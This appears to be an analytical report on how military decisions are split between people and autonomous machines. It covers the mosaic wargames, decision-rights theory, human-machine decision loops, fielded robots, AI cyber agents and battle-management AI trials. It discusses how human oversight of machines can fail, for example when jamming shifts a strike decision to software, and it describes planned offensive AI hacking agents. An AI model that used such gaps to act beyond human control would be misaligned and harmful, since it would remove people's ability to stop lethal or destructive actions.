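In a DARPA-sponsored report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, Clark, Patt and Schramm propose dividing the deciding function between people and a machine. People would command, which means setting the strategy and the tasks, and the machine would control, which means working out which units should do each task and how.

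A commander first enters an estimate of the enemy's strength and a list of tasks, with the priority, timing, location and acceptable risk of each. The control system identifies the units it can reach, and the commander chooses which to make available. The system then requests bids from those units, and each replies with its position, condition and capabilities. The system assembles the best bids into kill chains, predicts how they would perform and proposes one or more plans. The commander picks a plan or changes the tasks and runs the system again. At first a human staff would send the orders, but later the system might send them itself.

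The links that survive jamming also determine who commands whom. If the enemy cuts a force in two, the control system divides it into cells and gives each cell a commander who can still communicate with its units. That commander may be very junior and have almost no staff. Clark and colleagues think such officers tend to make poor decisions or fall back on predictable tactics, and they want the machine to do the planning that a staff would have done.

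The division is less clean than the words "command" and "control" suggest, because the system also decides which units answer to which officer and which plans that officer sees. Clark and colleagues do set a limit, since they describe a system that would choose its own tasks and approve its own plans only to contrast it with their proposal.

They tested the proposal in three wargames set around 2035. The scenarios were an evacuation from the Democratic Republic of Congo, an attack on American allies by a regional power, and a campaign against enemy sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. A traditional team used the forces the Pentagon already planned to buy and planned in the usual way. A mosaic team had a force of roughly equal overall capability and a simplified stand-in for the control system.

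In the third and hardest game, both teams wanted to attack across the whole region at once, and only the mosaic team managed it. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases. The traditional team was still attacking missile launchers in the last phase, and it spent so long planning its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth. The mosaic team lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third as much as the units the traditional team lost.

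This is thin evidence about real war, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons. The mosaic side had more people planning. The designers treated the problems of supply, communications, autonomy and machine control as already solved. The enemy followed a script that the organisers adjusted, so the games could not show whether a complicated force confuses an opponent, which is the concept's central claim. Clark and colleagues measured complexity as the natural logarithm of the number of possible combinations of sensors, command nodes and effectors, so a force made of many small parts will score well whether or not it confuses an enemy commander.

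In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in how many actions it could run at once, because returning players assumed that crewed units would work out their own tactics. Delegating to people may therefore provide some of the benefit of machine control, although the team slowed down again once losses mounted and tactics needed closer attention.

Mosaic players mostly accepted the system's plans without much analysis, and the simplified software gave them little to analyse. Players who disliked all three plans on offer could not write their own. They had to change the tasks and request new plans, which kept them from falling back on habit. Many also relied on a single score attached to each plan, which Clark and colleagues say was not a true measure of the force's capability. A person formally made every choice, but often by picking from three machine-made plans with the help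 of a machine-made score.

### Alberts on decision rights

David Alberts, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, frames the problem in terms of decision rights. He and Kott had earlier written that someone must allocate these rights among people and machines. In 2017 he added that armed forces had been doing so routinely, often without recognising it, and asked them to consider explicitly which rights they delegate to "non-human entities". These entities may be robots or network software that no soldier ever sees.

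On this account, a machine's autonomy depends on the authority delegated to it, not just on its capability. Alberts and Conley (2015), in *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy*, define automation as delegating selected decision rights to agents that work within specified rules, and autonomy as delegating rights within a commander's intent. They apply the definition of autonomy to "humans, robots, and software agents". Clark and colleagues also treat autonomy as a way of dividing authority rather than a property of a machine.

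A decision right is useful only if its holder also has information and a means of communication. Alberts describes three linked networks. The decision network consists of the people and machines that may decide, together with their rights and their authority over one another. The information network consists of sensors and processing centres. The communications network carries messages within and between the other two. An officer with the right to veto a strike but no radio link cannot use that right, and a program with the right to choose targets but no camera feed would be choosing without the information it needs.

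A damaged network can also move decisions without anyone intending it. According to Alberts, case studies and anecdotes suggest that when a different arrangement replaces the one commanders chose, they usually believe theirs is still working as designed. For instance, if a targeting program must wait for an officer's approval unless its link to her fails, an enemy can pass the decision to the program by jamming the link.

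Alberts describes a machine's autonomy by the kinds of decision it may make and by whether someone can override it. An override can change from one moment to the next. He cites a NASA scale for human spaceflight that allocates work separately for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For acting, the scale ranges from requiring the machine to get explicit approval to letting it act unconditionally and then inform the crew.

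To keep an override, a person must follow what the machine is doing, have the information to judge it and practise taking over. Alberts draws here on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating a process doesn't free people from staying engaged with it. He expects greater autonomy to complicate the human's task by adding variables to monitor. A force that automates decisions to save staff may still need some of those staff to monitor the machine.

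Alberts also wanted to know what a machine can do before anyone gives it the right to decide. He called this its "cognitive equivalence", meaning roughly the human thinking that the software can match. The type of decision mattered more to him than the number. Choosing from prepared options is simple even if a machine does it a million times, while generating the options is complex. Uncertainty and the need to interpret new information make either task harder. Alberts had no scale for measuring cognitive equivalence and called for a major research effort to build one. Language-model agents now generate options readily, so producing a list is weaker evidence of a machine's ability than it was in 2017. Measuring the quality of the options is still harder than checking that a machine can produce them.

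### Blaha's machine loop

Sensing, deciding and acting leave out orientation, the step that Boyd cared about most. In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, Leslie Blaha of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States restores orientation and gives the machine its own loop, with the same four steps and the same feedback as a person's.

The largest differences are in what shapes the orientation:

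| In Boyd's loop for a person | In Blaha's loop for a machine |
|---|---|
| Genetic heritage | Chip architecture |
| Cultural traditions | Operating system |
| Previous experience | Machine intelligence, such as learned parameters and databases |
| New information | New information, as sensor data and changes inside its algorithms |
| Analysis and synthesis | Analysis and synthesis, by different means |
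| No equivalent | Human models, an optional addition |

Some of these pairs match more closely than others. An operating system sets formats and languages, as a culture does, but two drones with the same operating system may respond differently to the same image because their developers trained them on different data. "Machine intelligence" probably covers most of what matters in a fight.

The most original part is the human models, mathematical descriptions of how people perceive, decide and tire, which let the machine predict its user's state as well as its own. Blaha gives the example of a future fighter jet that checks whether its pilot is about to faint from lack of oxygen, sounds calm on the radio or trusts the drone flying alongside. Blaha sees this as an advantage machines have over people, who can't be programmed to reason like machines. The same models could help a machine anticipate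 and disrupt an enemy's decisions.

Replacing a person with a machine therefore changes the information behind a decision as well as its speed. The officer at the bridge remembers last week's decoy and wonders whether this is another. A program trained before last week has no information about that decoy unless someone updates it. Both receive the same track and send orders in the same format, so the network would handle them the same way.

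Blaha describes two ways to join the two loops. In the concurrent arrangement, the person and the machine work independently and occasionally exchange messages. This suits a drone that flies into defended airspace and loses contact for a while, but each may act on outdated information from the other. In the integrated arrangement, the output of one loop is the input of the other. For example, a satellite controller sees only what the machine displays. If either the person or the machine drops out, the joint loop stops, unless the designers have provided a way to fall back on the concurrent arrangement.

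Either partner can also be "out of the loop" in the sense of having lost track of what is going on. People usually blame this on the human becoming complacent or inattentive. Blaha points out that a machine can make the same kind of error if it misses a message from its human partner or has a wrong model of that person. It may then reason logically about behaviour that isn't happening.

Blaha's loop is mainly a model of software that analyses data for people. The software's actions mostly change the machine's own processes or what appears on a screen. Blaha expected that machines would rarely be allowed to knowingly harm people, particularly in war. The loop can also describe a weapon, but Blaha did not use it to argue that a weapon should be allowed to fire.

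### A worked example

In this invented example, the officer defending the bridge has three sensors, which are the radar, a patrol and a drone's camera. The two deciders are the officer herself and a targeting program. The three effectors are the howitzer, an attack drone and the jammer. Any sensor can feed either decider, and either decider can order the use of any effector, so there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible chains.

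Now suppose her superiors require a human decision for every attack. Only the chains through the officer remain, so there are 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 chains. If the patrol's radio then fails, there are 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. On the logarithmic measure from the CSBA wargames, complexity falls from about 2.9 to 2.2 and then to 1.8.

All six chains now depend on one person. If the enemy cuts her off, no chains remain, although two sensors, three effectors and the program still work. Letting the program decide would restore all six. A second officer with her own link would also restore them, so a force can make the decision step harder to knock out without giving a machine any authority.

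Counting chains also leaves out time. Suppose a track is usable for 30 seconds, after which the vehicle has moved too far for anyone to aim at the old position. The officer needs 60 seconds to decide, and the program needs 1 second. Messages arrive instantly, and an effector only has to start its attack within the 30 seconds.

If the officer must approve each attack, the program proposes one after 1 second and she finishes considering it at second 61, which is 31 seconds too late. As a result, none of the six chains works in practice.

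If she has a veto, the program can announce its intention at second 1 and wait until second 30 before attacking. All six chains work, but she gets only 29 of the 60 seconds she needs, so she can stop the attack on a hunch but not on a finished judgement. Giving her the full 60 seconds would make the attack as late as it was under approval. Whether she can still stop the attack after second 30 depends on the effector. Unlike a shell, a drone that sets off at second 30 and needs 45 seconds to arrive can still turn back when she makes up her mind at second 61, provided its own camera can find the vehicle again.

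With advance authorisation, she decides which attacks to permit before any vehicle appears. She might permit attacks on uncrewed military vehicles on one stretch of road, before dusk, with nobody within 200 metres. When a track arrives, the program checks these conditions and gives the order at second 1, with 29 seconds to spare. All six combinations of sensor and effector work, but she has approved a class of vehicles without considering this one. If the program mistakes a tractor for a military vehicle and misses the farmer driving it, she has no chance to correct the mistake. Whether this counts as the "human decision" that her superiors require depends on whether they meant a decision about each attack.

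| Arrangement | Attack starts | What the officer has judged | Chains that work in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Second 61, too late | This vehicle, fully | 0 of 6 |
| Veto | Second 30 | This vehicle, for 29 of the 60 seconds she needs | 6 of 6 |
| Advance authorisation | Second 1 | A class of vehicles, beforehand | 6 of 6, if the program finds that the conditions are met |

Even when the person is slow, the decision need not pass to the machine. If the drone's camera could follow the vehicle and keep the track good for 90 seconds, approval would work for every chain that starts with the camera. Another solution is to give people more options and reduce the harm that a wrong choice does, so that they can safely decide faster. Timothy Grayson, who succeeded Burns at DARPA, prefers this approach in *Human, Machine, War*, a collection edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie (2025). He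 argues that AI applied to a bad set of options will speed up decisions only marginally. For example, the officer may need 60 seconds before she fires a shell but only 10 before she switches on a jammer, because she can switch it off again. She could then approve the jamming at second 11, and both chains that end in the jammer would work under the strictest of the three arrangements.

### Interchangeable in what sense?

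Calling a person and a machine interchangeable can mean that they perform the same function, perform it equally well, have the same authority to perform it, or bear the same responsibility for the result. The sources support only the claim about function.

These writers openly claim that people and machines perform the same function. Magnuson quotes Patt on connecting sensors to everything that can make a decision. The CSBA score counts combinations of nodes but doesn't measure how well any node decides. Alberts thinks it makes sense to extend the idea of a decision node from people to machines, and Blaha draws both loops on the same diagram. This is a reasonable description of a network, because an officer and a targeting program can receive the same track and send the same order.

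None of these sources claims that people and machines perform equally well. The bidding in the CSBA proposal is meant to find the unit best placed for a task, which would be pointless if they did. Clark and colleagues credit people with flexibility and creative insight, and machines with speed and scale. Alberts would measure a program's cognitive equivalence before delegating anything to it. In the invented example, the program is sixty times faster than the officer, but finding out which of them is more often right would take tests of actual teams.

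Alberts comes closest to asserting equal authority. In his account, a machine can hold a decision right in the same network as a person, but someone has to delegate that right and may keep an override. These conditions alone don't distinguish machines from people, since a lieutenant's authority is also delegated and a captain can overrule it. The other sources are more restrictive. Clark and colleagues reserve command for people, although they expect commanders to accept more of the machine's recommendations as it builds a good record. General James Rainey, then head of US Army Futures Command, writes in the foreword to the collection by Wright and colleagues that the goal is to "offload risk and work to machines" and not to replace people, who would be freer to decide when to use lethal force. POST likewise describes the British targeting web as decision support for human operators.

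The comparison fails when it comes to responsibility. Alberts expects future software to exercise autonomy "responsibly", but explains in a footnote that the word covers the actions of both the agent and the human who delegated to it. Blaha observes that machines do not yet bear equal responsibility when a team loses track of events, and thinks they should if people are to treat them as equal teammates. Blaha has in mind failures such as not telling the operator what he needs to know. A designer can correct such a failure by changing the software, but that doesn't settle who should answer for a strike on the wrong vehicle.

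## What jobs do autonomous systems do in producing military effects?

Autonomous systems clear minefields, shoot down drones, strike targets, fly beside crewed aircraft and defend computer networks. In nearly all of these jobs, the machine performs some steps of the decision loop and a person performs the rest. A network diagram can't show how they divide the work, because a robot appears on it as one node whether it steers itself or a soldier steers it by radio.

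Soldiers steer many of the robots now used in war. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) describes a Ukrainian ground robot with a .50-calibre machine gun that held back Russian troops along one line of attack for several months. A human operator controlled it remotely, judging what was in front of it and deciding when to fire, so the operator was the effects agent rather than the robot.

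Remote control was enough for this job. The robot could hold the position without a soldier in it, which is useful because Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. But each robot occupies an operator and depends on a link that the enemy may be able to cut. Many drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming, but they still occupy an operator.

Manufacturers and armed forces often call remote-controlled machines autonomous. One way to check is to ask what the machine would keep doing if it lost its link to people. The gun robot would stop shooting, a truck with a stored route would keep driving, and a program that defends a network might keep doing its whole job. This test doesn't show who chose the target, though. A cruise missile, for example, flies on its own after launch, but to a place that a person picked.

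### Breaching obstacles

Breaching means opening a path through mines, wire and ditches, often under fire. *The US Army goes into the breach* (Sampson, 2026) counts it among the Army's deadliest missions. From 17 to 28 August 2026, the 20th Engineer Brigade tested machines for breaching at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0.

Soldiers drew routes on a screen and sent out Ford F-250 pickup trucks that Forterra had fitted with self-driving equipment. A crew from Safe Pro AI used algorithms to search aerial pictures for hidden mines. One truck placed a line charge, a long tube of explosive that blasts a lane through an obstacle. Another vehicle launched its line charge with a rocket. A turret on a third truck guarded the group against drones, while small Bumblebee V2 drones flew out one after another from a shipping container called the Bee Hive.

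People therefore chose where to breach, and the trucks drove there. Neither the Army's own account, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026), nor Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) specifies who or what set off the charges. Allums calls the trucks both "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", and "semi-autonomous" seems more accurate.

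The experiment is good evidence that soldiers can get several firms' machines to work on one problem, but weak evidence of how those machines would perform in battle. Allums reports that the trucks cleared the obstacles but gives no figures for how long a breach took or how often a machine failed, and a training range has no enemy trying to stop the trucks.

Much of the appeal of such machines is their low cost, and the Army calls them "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. An assault breacher vehicle costs millions of dollars. Forterra's Phil Cotter argued to reporters that parts and maintenance are already available for an ordinary pickup. A unit could lose several pickups in one minefield and still get through if it had brought enough of them and the later trucks could drive around the wrecks.

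A separate programme is closer to a purchase. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Army chose four companies in July 2026 to build prototypes that can breach minefields and complex obstacles while the enemy watches and fires. The operators would be out of sight of the machines. The Army plans an assessment in early 2027. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Defense Department also scheduled a joint demonstration of ground robots in North Dakota for mid-October 2026.

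### Intercepting drones and missiles

Interception gives the human less time to decide, because a small drone may arrive seconds after anyone notices it. The Edda turret at Fort Bragg listens and watches for drones, follows them and aims a 12-gauge shotgun. Axios saw it shred two targets as they flew overhead. The machine did the observing and most of the aiming, but an Army caption describes the gun as a "human-authorized effector", so a person had to permit the shooting.

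That permission could be approval of each shot or advance authorisation to fire at any drone for, say, ten minutes. Allums reports that the truck shot down drones within seconds but doesn't say which form the permission took. A hurried judgement is less dangerous with a shotgun than with a missile, because the pellets lose force over a short distance.

Sky Sentinel, an anti-drone system used in Ukraine, performs similar steps. Visser describes it as finding and tracking targets autonomously and providing "firing solutions", the calculations of where to aim. It has shot down Shahed attack drones and, in some cases, cruise missiles. Visser's description is compatible with a person firing the weapon, because calculating where to aim is separate from deciding to fire.

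Sorting friendly aircraft from hostile ones may be harder than hitting them. A turret that can track a drone but can't tell whose it is still needs a person to identify it. The U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* describes a December 2025 exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, in which radars and air-defence vehicles tracked both drones and the Army's own Apache helicopters and sent the data to corps headquarters. *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which soldiers flew drones fast and low to see whether new sensors could detect, track and characterise them.

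### Striking targets

The word "autonomous" can be uninformative when applied to strike drones. Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack is a cheap one-way attack drone, a type that users don't expect to recover. The company took it to Operation Lethal Eagle, a 101st Airborne Division exercise, and called its flight there "a fully autonomous mission". UAS Vision's *Northrop Grumman Demos Lumberjack to US Army* adds that the drone switched to surveillance after finishing its strike operations, which suggests that the strikes did not destroy it.

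"Fully autonomous" could mean that Lumberjack found and chose a target, or only that it flew to one a soldier had chosen, which would leave the deciding step to the soldier. In ASDNews' *ngcs lumberjack advances battlefield capabilities* (2026), the division's spokesman was more restrained than the manufacturer, calling the exercise mainly readiness training and Lumberjack one of many systems in it.

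Visser divides the work between people and machines more clearly in an imagined strike on a building by two F-35A fighters. The pilots lose contact with headquarters soon after they enter the area. They check their fuel, the threats and the risk to bystanders, decide to go ahead with the attack, and release cruise missiles from a distance. After the pilots leave, each missile keeps observing and adjusts its own approach and aim point.

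At Fort Bragg, soldiers planned the Bumblebees' routes and operated the drones, so people kept most of the loop there too.

Armies also want machines to meet the enemy first. In WKDZ Radio's *101st Airborne Division Tests Next-Generation Drones During Live-Fire Exercise*, the warrant officer who coordinated the exercise recalled that his troops "always made first contact with a machine". ExecutiveGov reports that the U.S. Army has updated Field Manual 3-0, its operations manual, to tell forces to use sensors or small uncrewed platforms to initiate contact. The update is part of a doctrine overhaul that the Army announced in March 2026 in *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*.

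Soldiers use "contact" to mean seeing the enemy as well as shooting at them. A drone that spots a machine-gun position has made contact, and so has one that draws the gunner's fire. The new rule therefore changes who takes the first risk, but the soldiers behind can still choose what to attack.

### Jamming and deceiving

A force has to find a radio signal before jamming it, and recent American purchases concentrate on finding signals. In September 2026 the Army awarded Heaviside Industries $99 million for a spectrum analyser, which measures activity on radio frequencies, and RII $96.9 million for "AI-driven" sensors called Dragonfly. *Army Taps Heaviside, RII for $196M EW & SIGINT Work* (Jamison, 2026) lists both under electronic warfare and signals intelligence. These systems take over observation and perhaps some of the interpretation, but a person or another machine has to do the jamming.

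Deception is a newer job for robots. The U.S. Army's latest thinking on how to fight gives drones and ground robots a leading role in deceiving the enemy, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026). For example, people might decide to fake a headquarters in an empty wood, and ten cheap drones would transmit the way a real one does so that the enemy shells the wood.

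The effect of a deception is an enemy commander's mistaken belief. In Boyd's terms, the drones are attacking his orientation. It is hard for the decoys to finish the loop by checking their own results, because they can't detect whether the enemy believed them in the way a turret can detect a drone falling. Shells landing in the wood would be only indirect evidence that the deception worked, since the enemy might have meant to shell it anyway.

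### Flying as an armed wingman

A wingman supports a lead aircraft and follows its commander's plan. The US Air Force calls its uncrewed version the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the first two prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, began flying in 2025. Australia has the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing makes.

Visser imagines Ghost Bats flying with F-35As to suppress enemy air defences. The Ghost Bats hold formation by themselves, search with their sensors and classify what they find. When a new missile threat appears, they recommend changing the formation and pointing the sensors elsewhere. The mission commander, in one of the F-35As, checks the recommendation against the mission's priorities, sets limits, and then authorises the Ghost Bats to make small manoeuvres on their own. These manoeuvres occupy the enemy's radars while the crewed fighters attack.

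In this scenario, the uncrewed aircraft never fire. They serve as a distraction, and the commander makes all decisions about lethal force. The Ghost Bats have real but narrow authority, since they can choose each turn without the commander's approval. That saves the commander from steering several aircraft while flying another under threat. Visser built the scenario from published descriptions of the aircraft as a proposal for dividing the work, so it can't show how often the recommendations would be good.

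Visser cites a flight test, Lockheed Martin's Have Raider demonstration, in which an experimental F-16 stood in for an uncrewed aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin, the F-16 flew in formation with a crewed aircraft, planned and carried out strike missions, and reacted to changing threats.

The Army's version gives drones a smaller role. It pairs them with crewed helicopters so that the crews can use the drones' sensors to aim at targets over the horizon (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*). The crews can still do every other step themselves.

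### Defending and attacking networks

Plans for network defence give software the largest share of the loop. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), written for a NATO research group, sets out a design for an agent that runs on a computer inside a vehicle, ship or drone and fights malware that has already got in.

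The agent carries out almost the whole decision loop. It gathers data from the computer, works out the system's state, plans possible responses, selects one and carries it out, monitoring the execution and effects so it can adjust. It would also learn from experience, because malware changes quickly, and hide, because the malware may search for it.

Kott and colleagues gave the agent so much freedom because they expected human help to be unavailable. Specialists at a distant headquarters can't help if the enemy is jamming the vehicle's radio or the crew is keeping radio silence. Crews rarely have the skill or time to fight malware, and a drone has no crew. The design lets a remote controller observe, direct and modify the agent whenever the communication link allows.

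They also accepted the danger that the agent might break the computer it defends by deleting important software or corrupting data. They limited destructive actions to the computer where the agent resides and put those actions under rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may attack. As far as they knew, no agent with all these abilities existed in 2019.

The US Army is seeking something similar through Project Griffin. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents would analyse data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive actions themselves, such as changing a firewall or patching a flaw. The agents would have to tell real attacks from false alarms and automatically record their actions. People would have a master kill switch and an undo function.

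These controls don't fit neatly into the usual categories of in, on and out of the loop. People wouldn't approve each firewall change, and they wouldn't have time to veto changes made at machine speed. They would instead correct the agents afterwards. That is more acceptable for a firewall than for a howitzer because an administrator can reverse a firewall rule, although reversing it won't deliver a warning that the rule has already blocked.

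An Army official had a different concern. Agents are themselves software that an enemy can attack, so a network full of vulnerable agents could be worse off than one without them (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*). The Army has since picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the project (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

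Another Army group, Task Force Lexington, has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents, with roles such as network analyst (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Copying a human team's roles is a convenient way to begin because people already know what an analyst should produce, but it may also carry over divisions of labor that exist only because one person can't do everything.

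The US Army has chosen a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, its plan for offensive AI hacking agents. In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), one expert warns, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" The 2019 defensive design avoided much of this problem by keeping destructive actions on one friendly computer. An attacking agent has to work on other people's machines. If a person approves only the target, the software chooses the route, which might pass through a hospital's network on the way to a military server.

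### What the US Army asks of uncrewed systems

The US Army's plans now bring these separate jobs together. *How the Army Fights* (U.S. Army, 2026), a guide from General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, covers war above the level of individual battles. It organises land power into four elements: convergence, strike, close battle and endurance. Peck (2026), in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*, explains these as disrupting the enemy's command, hitting its forces with firepower, assaulting with ground troops, and surviving the enemy's response.

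LaNeve wants robotics, autonomous systems, AI and defences against drones to reach units "at scale", with command and supply arrangements that keep up. A brigade with a thousand drones also needs enough batteries, repairs and radio frequencies for them, as well as people to direct them. LaNeve also wants the Army to sense, decide, move and strike faster, yet he describes soldiers as its decisive advantage and war as a human contest of wills, and treats the machines as additions to the soldiers' strength.

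Oliverio summarises a stronger argument for scale from two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester. They think autonomy matters once a brigade has enough machines, doing enough different jobs, to change how the whole brigade fights. Some machines would go ahead to find the enemy, obstacles and usable routes, others would jam, deceive or shoot down drones, and others would carry supplies through exposed ground. This is plausible, but none of the trials at Fort Bragg was large enough to test it.

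The US military is reorganising around autonomous systems faster than evidence about them is accumulating. On 30 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, put the Pentagon's budget request for drones and counter-drone technology at $74 billion, part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare.

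The next day, acting Army secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of an Army counterpart, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Telle's memo did not specify the command's leader, location or start date. By 13 October, the Army had converted an existing headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, into FASCOM and decided that a three-star general would lead it, but had not named one. *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) describes FASCOM as the Army's component of Hegseth's new command.

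FASCOM's first tasks are at the level of the corps, a formation of several divisions. Lawrence's article on the command lists autonomous artillery and watercraft units, and formations for armoured reconnaissance, breaching, aerial surveillance, and mixed crewed and uncrewed helicopters. The memo also created new work for people. Demarest (2026), in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, reports that Telle opened two specialist jobs to all units that could use them. One is for soldiers who specialise in small drones, and the other is for robotics technicians, whose first class graduated in October.

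### Software that shapes what others fire at

Some of the most influential machines in a strike are unarmed and help people find targets. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use software to detect objects in drone video. Today's Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, puts data from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff pass them to a unit that can attack. The US Department of War reports that troops at the Scarlet Dragon exercise in December 2025 tested drones and counter-drone equipment while sharing targeting data through Maven. It also included an experimental "mothership" drone that released smaller drones to observe a wider area.

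Maven mainly helps with observing and orienting. Its users still have to judge whether a mark on the map is a real target and whether they may attack it. But the software affects that judgement, because people give less thought to vehicles that never appear on the map.

Sensors can have the same influence. In another of Visser's scenarios, a surveillance drone and a crewed intelligence aircraft are watching a group of islands when hostile ships arrive and scatter. The drone changes its own sensor priorities. The mission commander then reviews the result and decides whether to propose a strike, but the drone has already determined which ships the commander knows most about.

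Matching software goes a step further and pairs targets with weapons. An invented example shows how. Suppose the officer at the bridge has one howitzer and one attack drone, and there are two targets, an enemy radar and a truck. She rates the radar at 10 points and the truck at 4. The program has estimates of each weapon's chance of success:

| | Radar | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzer | 30% | 60% |
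| Drone | 80% | 90% |

The drone is the better weapon against both the truck and the radar, but it can attack only one. If it attacks the truck and the howitzer attacks the radar, the expected score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.6. If they swap targets, the expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 10.4, so the program proposes the swap.

Suppose she learns that the truck is carrying ammunition to the enemy's guns, and she raises its value to 20. Sending the drone after the truck now scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 21, and sending it after the radar scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 20. The program reverses its recommendation, although nothing about the weapons has changed. The arithmetic is easier to automate than the values, which are judgements about the battle. If a software company set those values months earlier, it has made part of the officer's decision for her. The scores also leave out anyone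 living beside the road unless someone has included them.

AI agents that do staff work cover more of the loop because they can gather reports, compare plans and draft orders. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy led to the Agent Network project for commanders' staffs and also set up Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology firms develop new ways of fighting with AI. Visser considers a case for an "autonomous commanding officer", meaning software that would interpret data and propose courses of action when a unit has lost touch with headquarters, with a human keeping the authority to choose.

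Such software normally supports an effects agent rather than being one, because someone else must still act on its output. The same is true of an intelligence officer, however important the officer's work is. The software becomes an effects agent when its output goes straight to an effector. For example, a program that recommends blocking an internet address is not an effects agent, but it becomes one if it has permission to change the firewall.

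A single setting may determine whether software only advises or can act without approval, so a product's name is a poor guide to its role. Some cases also fall between the two roles. If an officer approves every proposal within two seconds, the software is formally still an adviser, but removing her would hardly change which targets the force attacks.

### Who does which step

| Job | Example | Machine's steps | Human's steps | Maturity |
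|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding ground | Ukrainian gun robot | Carries the gun | Judges, decides and fires, all by remote control | Fielded |
| Breaching | Sandhills trucks | Drive the route and place the charge | Choose the place and route, send the trucks | Tested |
| Intercepting | Sky Sentinel | Finds and tracks targets, calculates the aim | Role in firing unclear | Fielded |
| Intercepting | Edda turret | Finds, tracks and aims | Authorise the shooting | Tested |
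| Striking | Lumberjack | Flies the mission; its role in choosing targets is unclear | Role unclear | Tested |
| Jamming | Dragonfly sensors | Observe radio signals | Decide whether to jam | Production contract awarded |
| Deceiving | Decoy drones | Act out a false story | Choose the story and judge whether it worked | Proposed |
| Flying as a wingman | Ghost Bat | Searches, classifies, recommends and makes small manoeuvres | Set limits and control lethal force | Aircraft flying; this division of work proposed |
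| Defending networks | Project Griffin | Detects, decides and acts | Set the rules, stop or undo actions | Pilot in development |
| Attacking networks | ECHOTRIBBLE | Would find a way to the target | Not settled publicly | Proposed; bid chosen |
| Finding targets | Maven | Combines data and marks possible targets | Check the target, decide and order the attack | Fielded |
| Staff work | Agent Network | Scans data and presents options | Choose an option and give orders | Launched June 2026 |

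## How well do mixed human-machine teams perform in tests?

A mixed team can do better than people alone but worse than the machine alone, so a test result depends on what researchers compare the team with. Most military tests compare it only with people. These tests usually take place in planning rooms, simulators and online surveys, because field trials such as those at Fort Bragg have produced few figures.

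### Planning with and without AI

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Air battle managers direct aircraft and other units during a fight. In each experiment, software developers work beside them and write tools for one step of their job. In Las Vegas, both groups then work through a simulated battle.

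In the first round, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers judged which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for each object they encountered, from attacking it to resupplying it. They did one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with prototypes from four companies and a military coding team. Colonel Christopher Cannon reported in the Air Force's release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), that the tools cut average decision time seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

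The battle managers worked without the tools first, so practice could explain part of the gain. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but giving half the crews the tools first would have removed the doubt. The release also omits the number of crews and the actual times, so a reader can't tell whether decision time fell from seven minutes to one or from seven seconds to one.

The second round, that summer, involved choosing the best available weapon for a known target, the same problem as matching the howitzer and the drone to the radar and the truck. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.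 According to the release, the software was as accurate as people. It also mentions a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid, but one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

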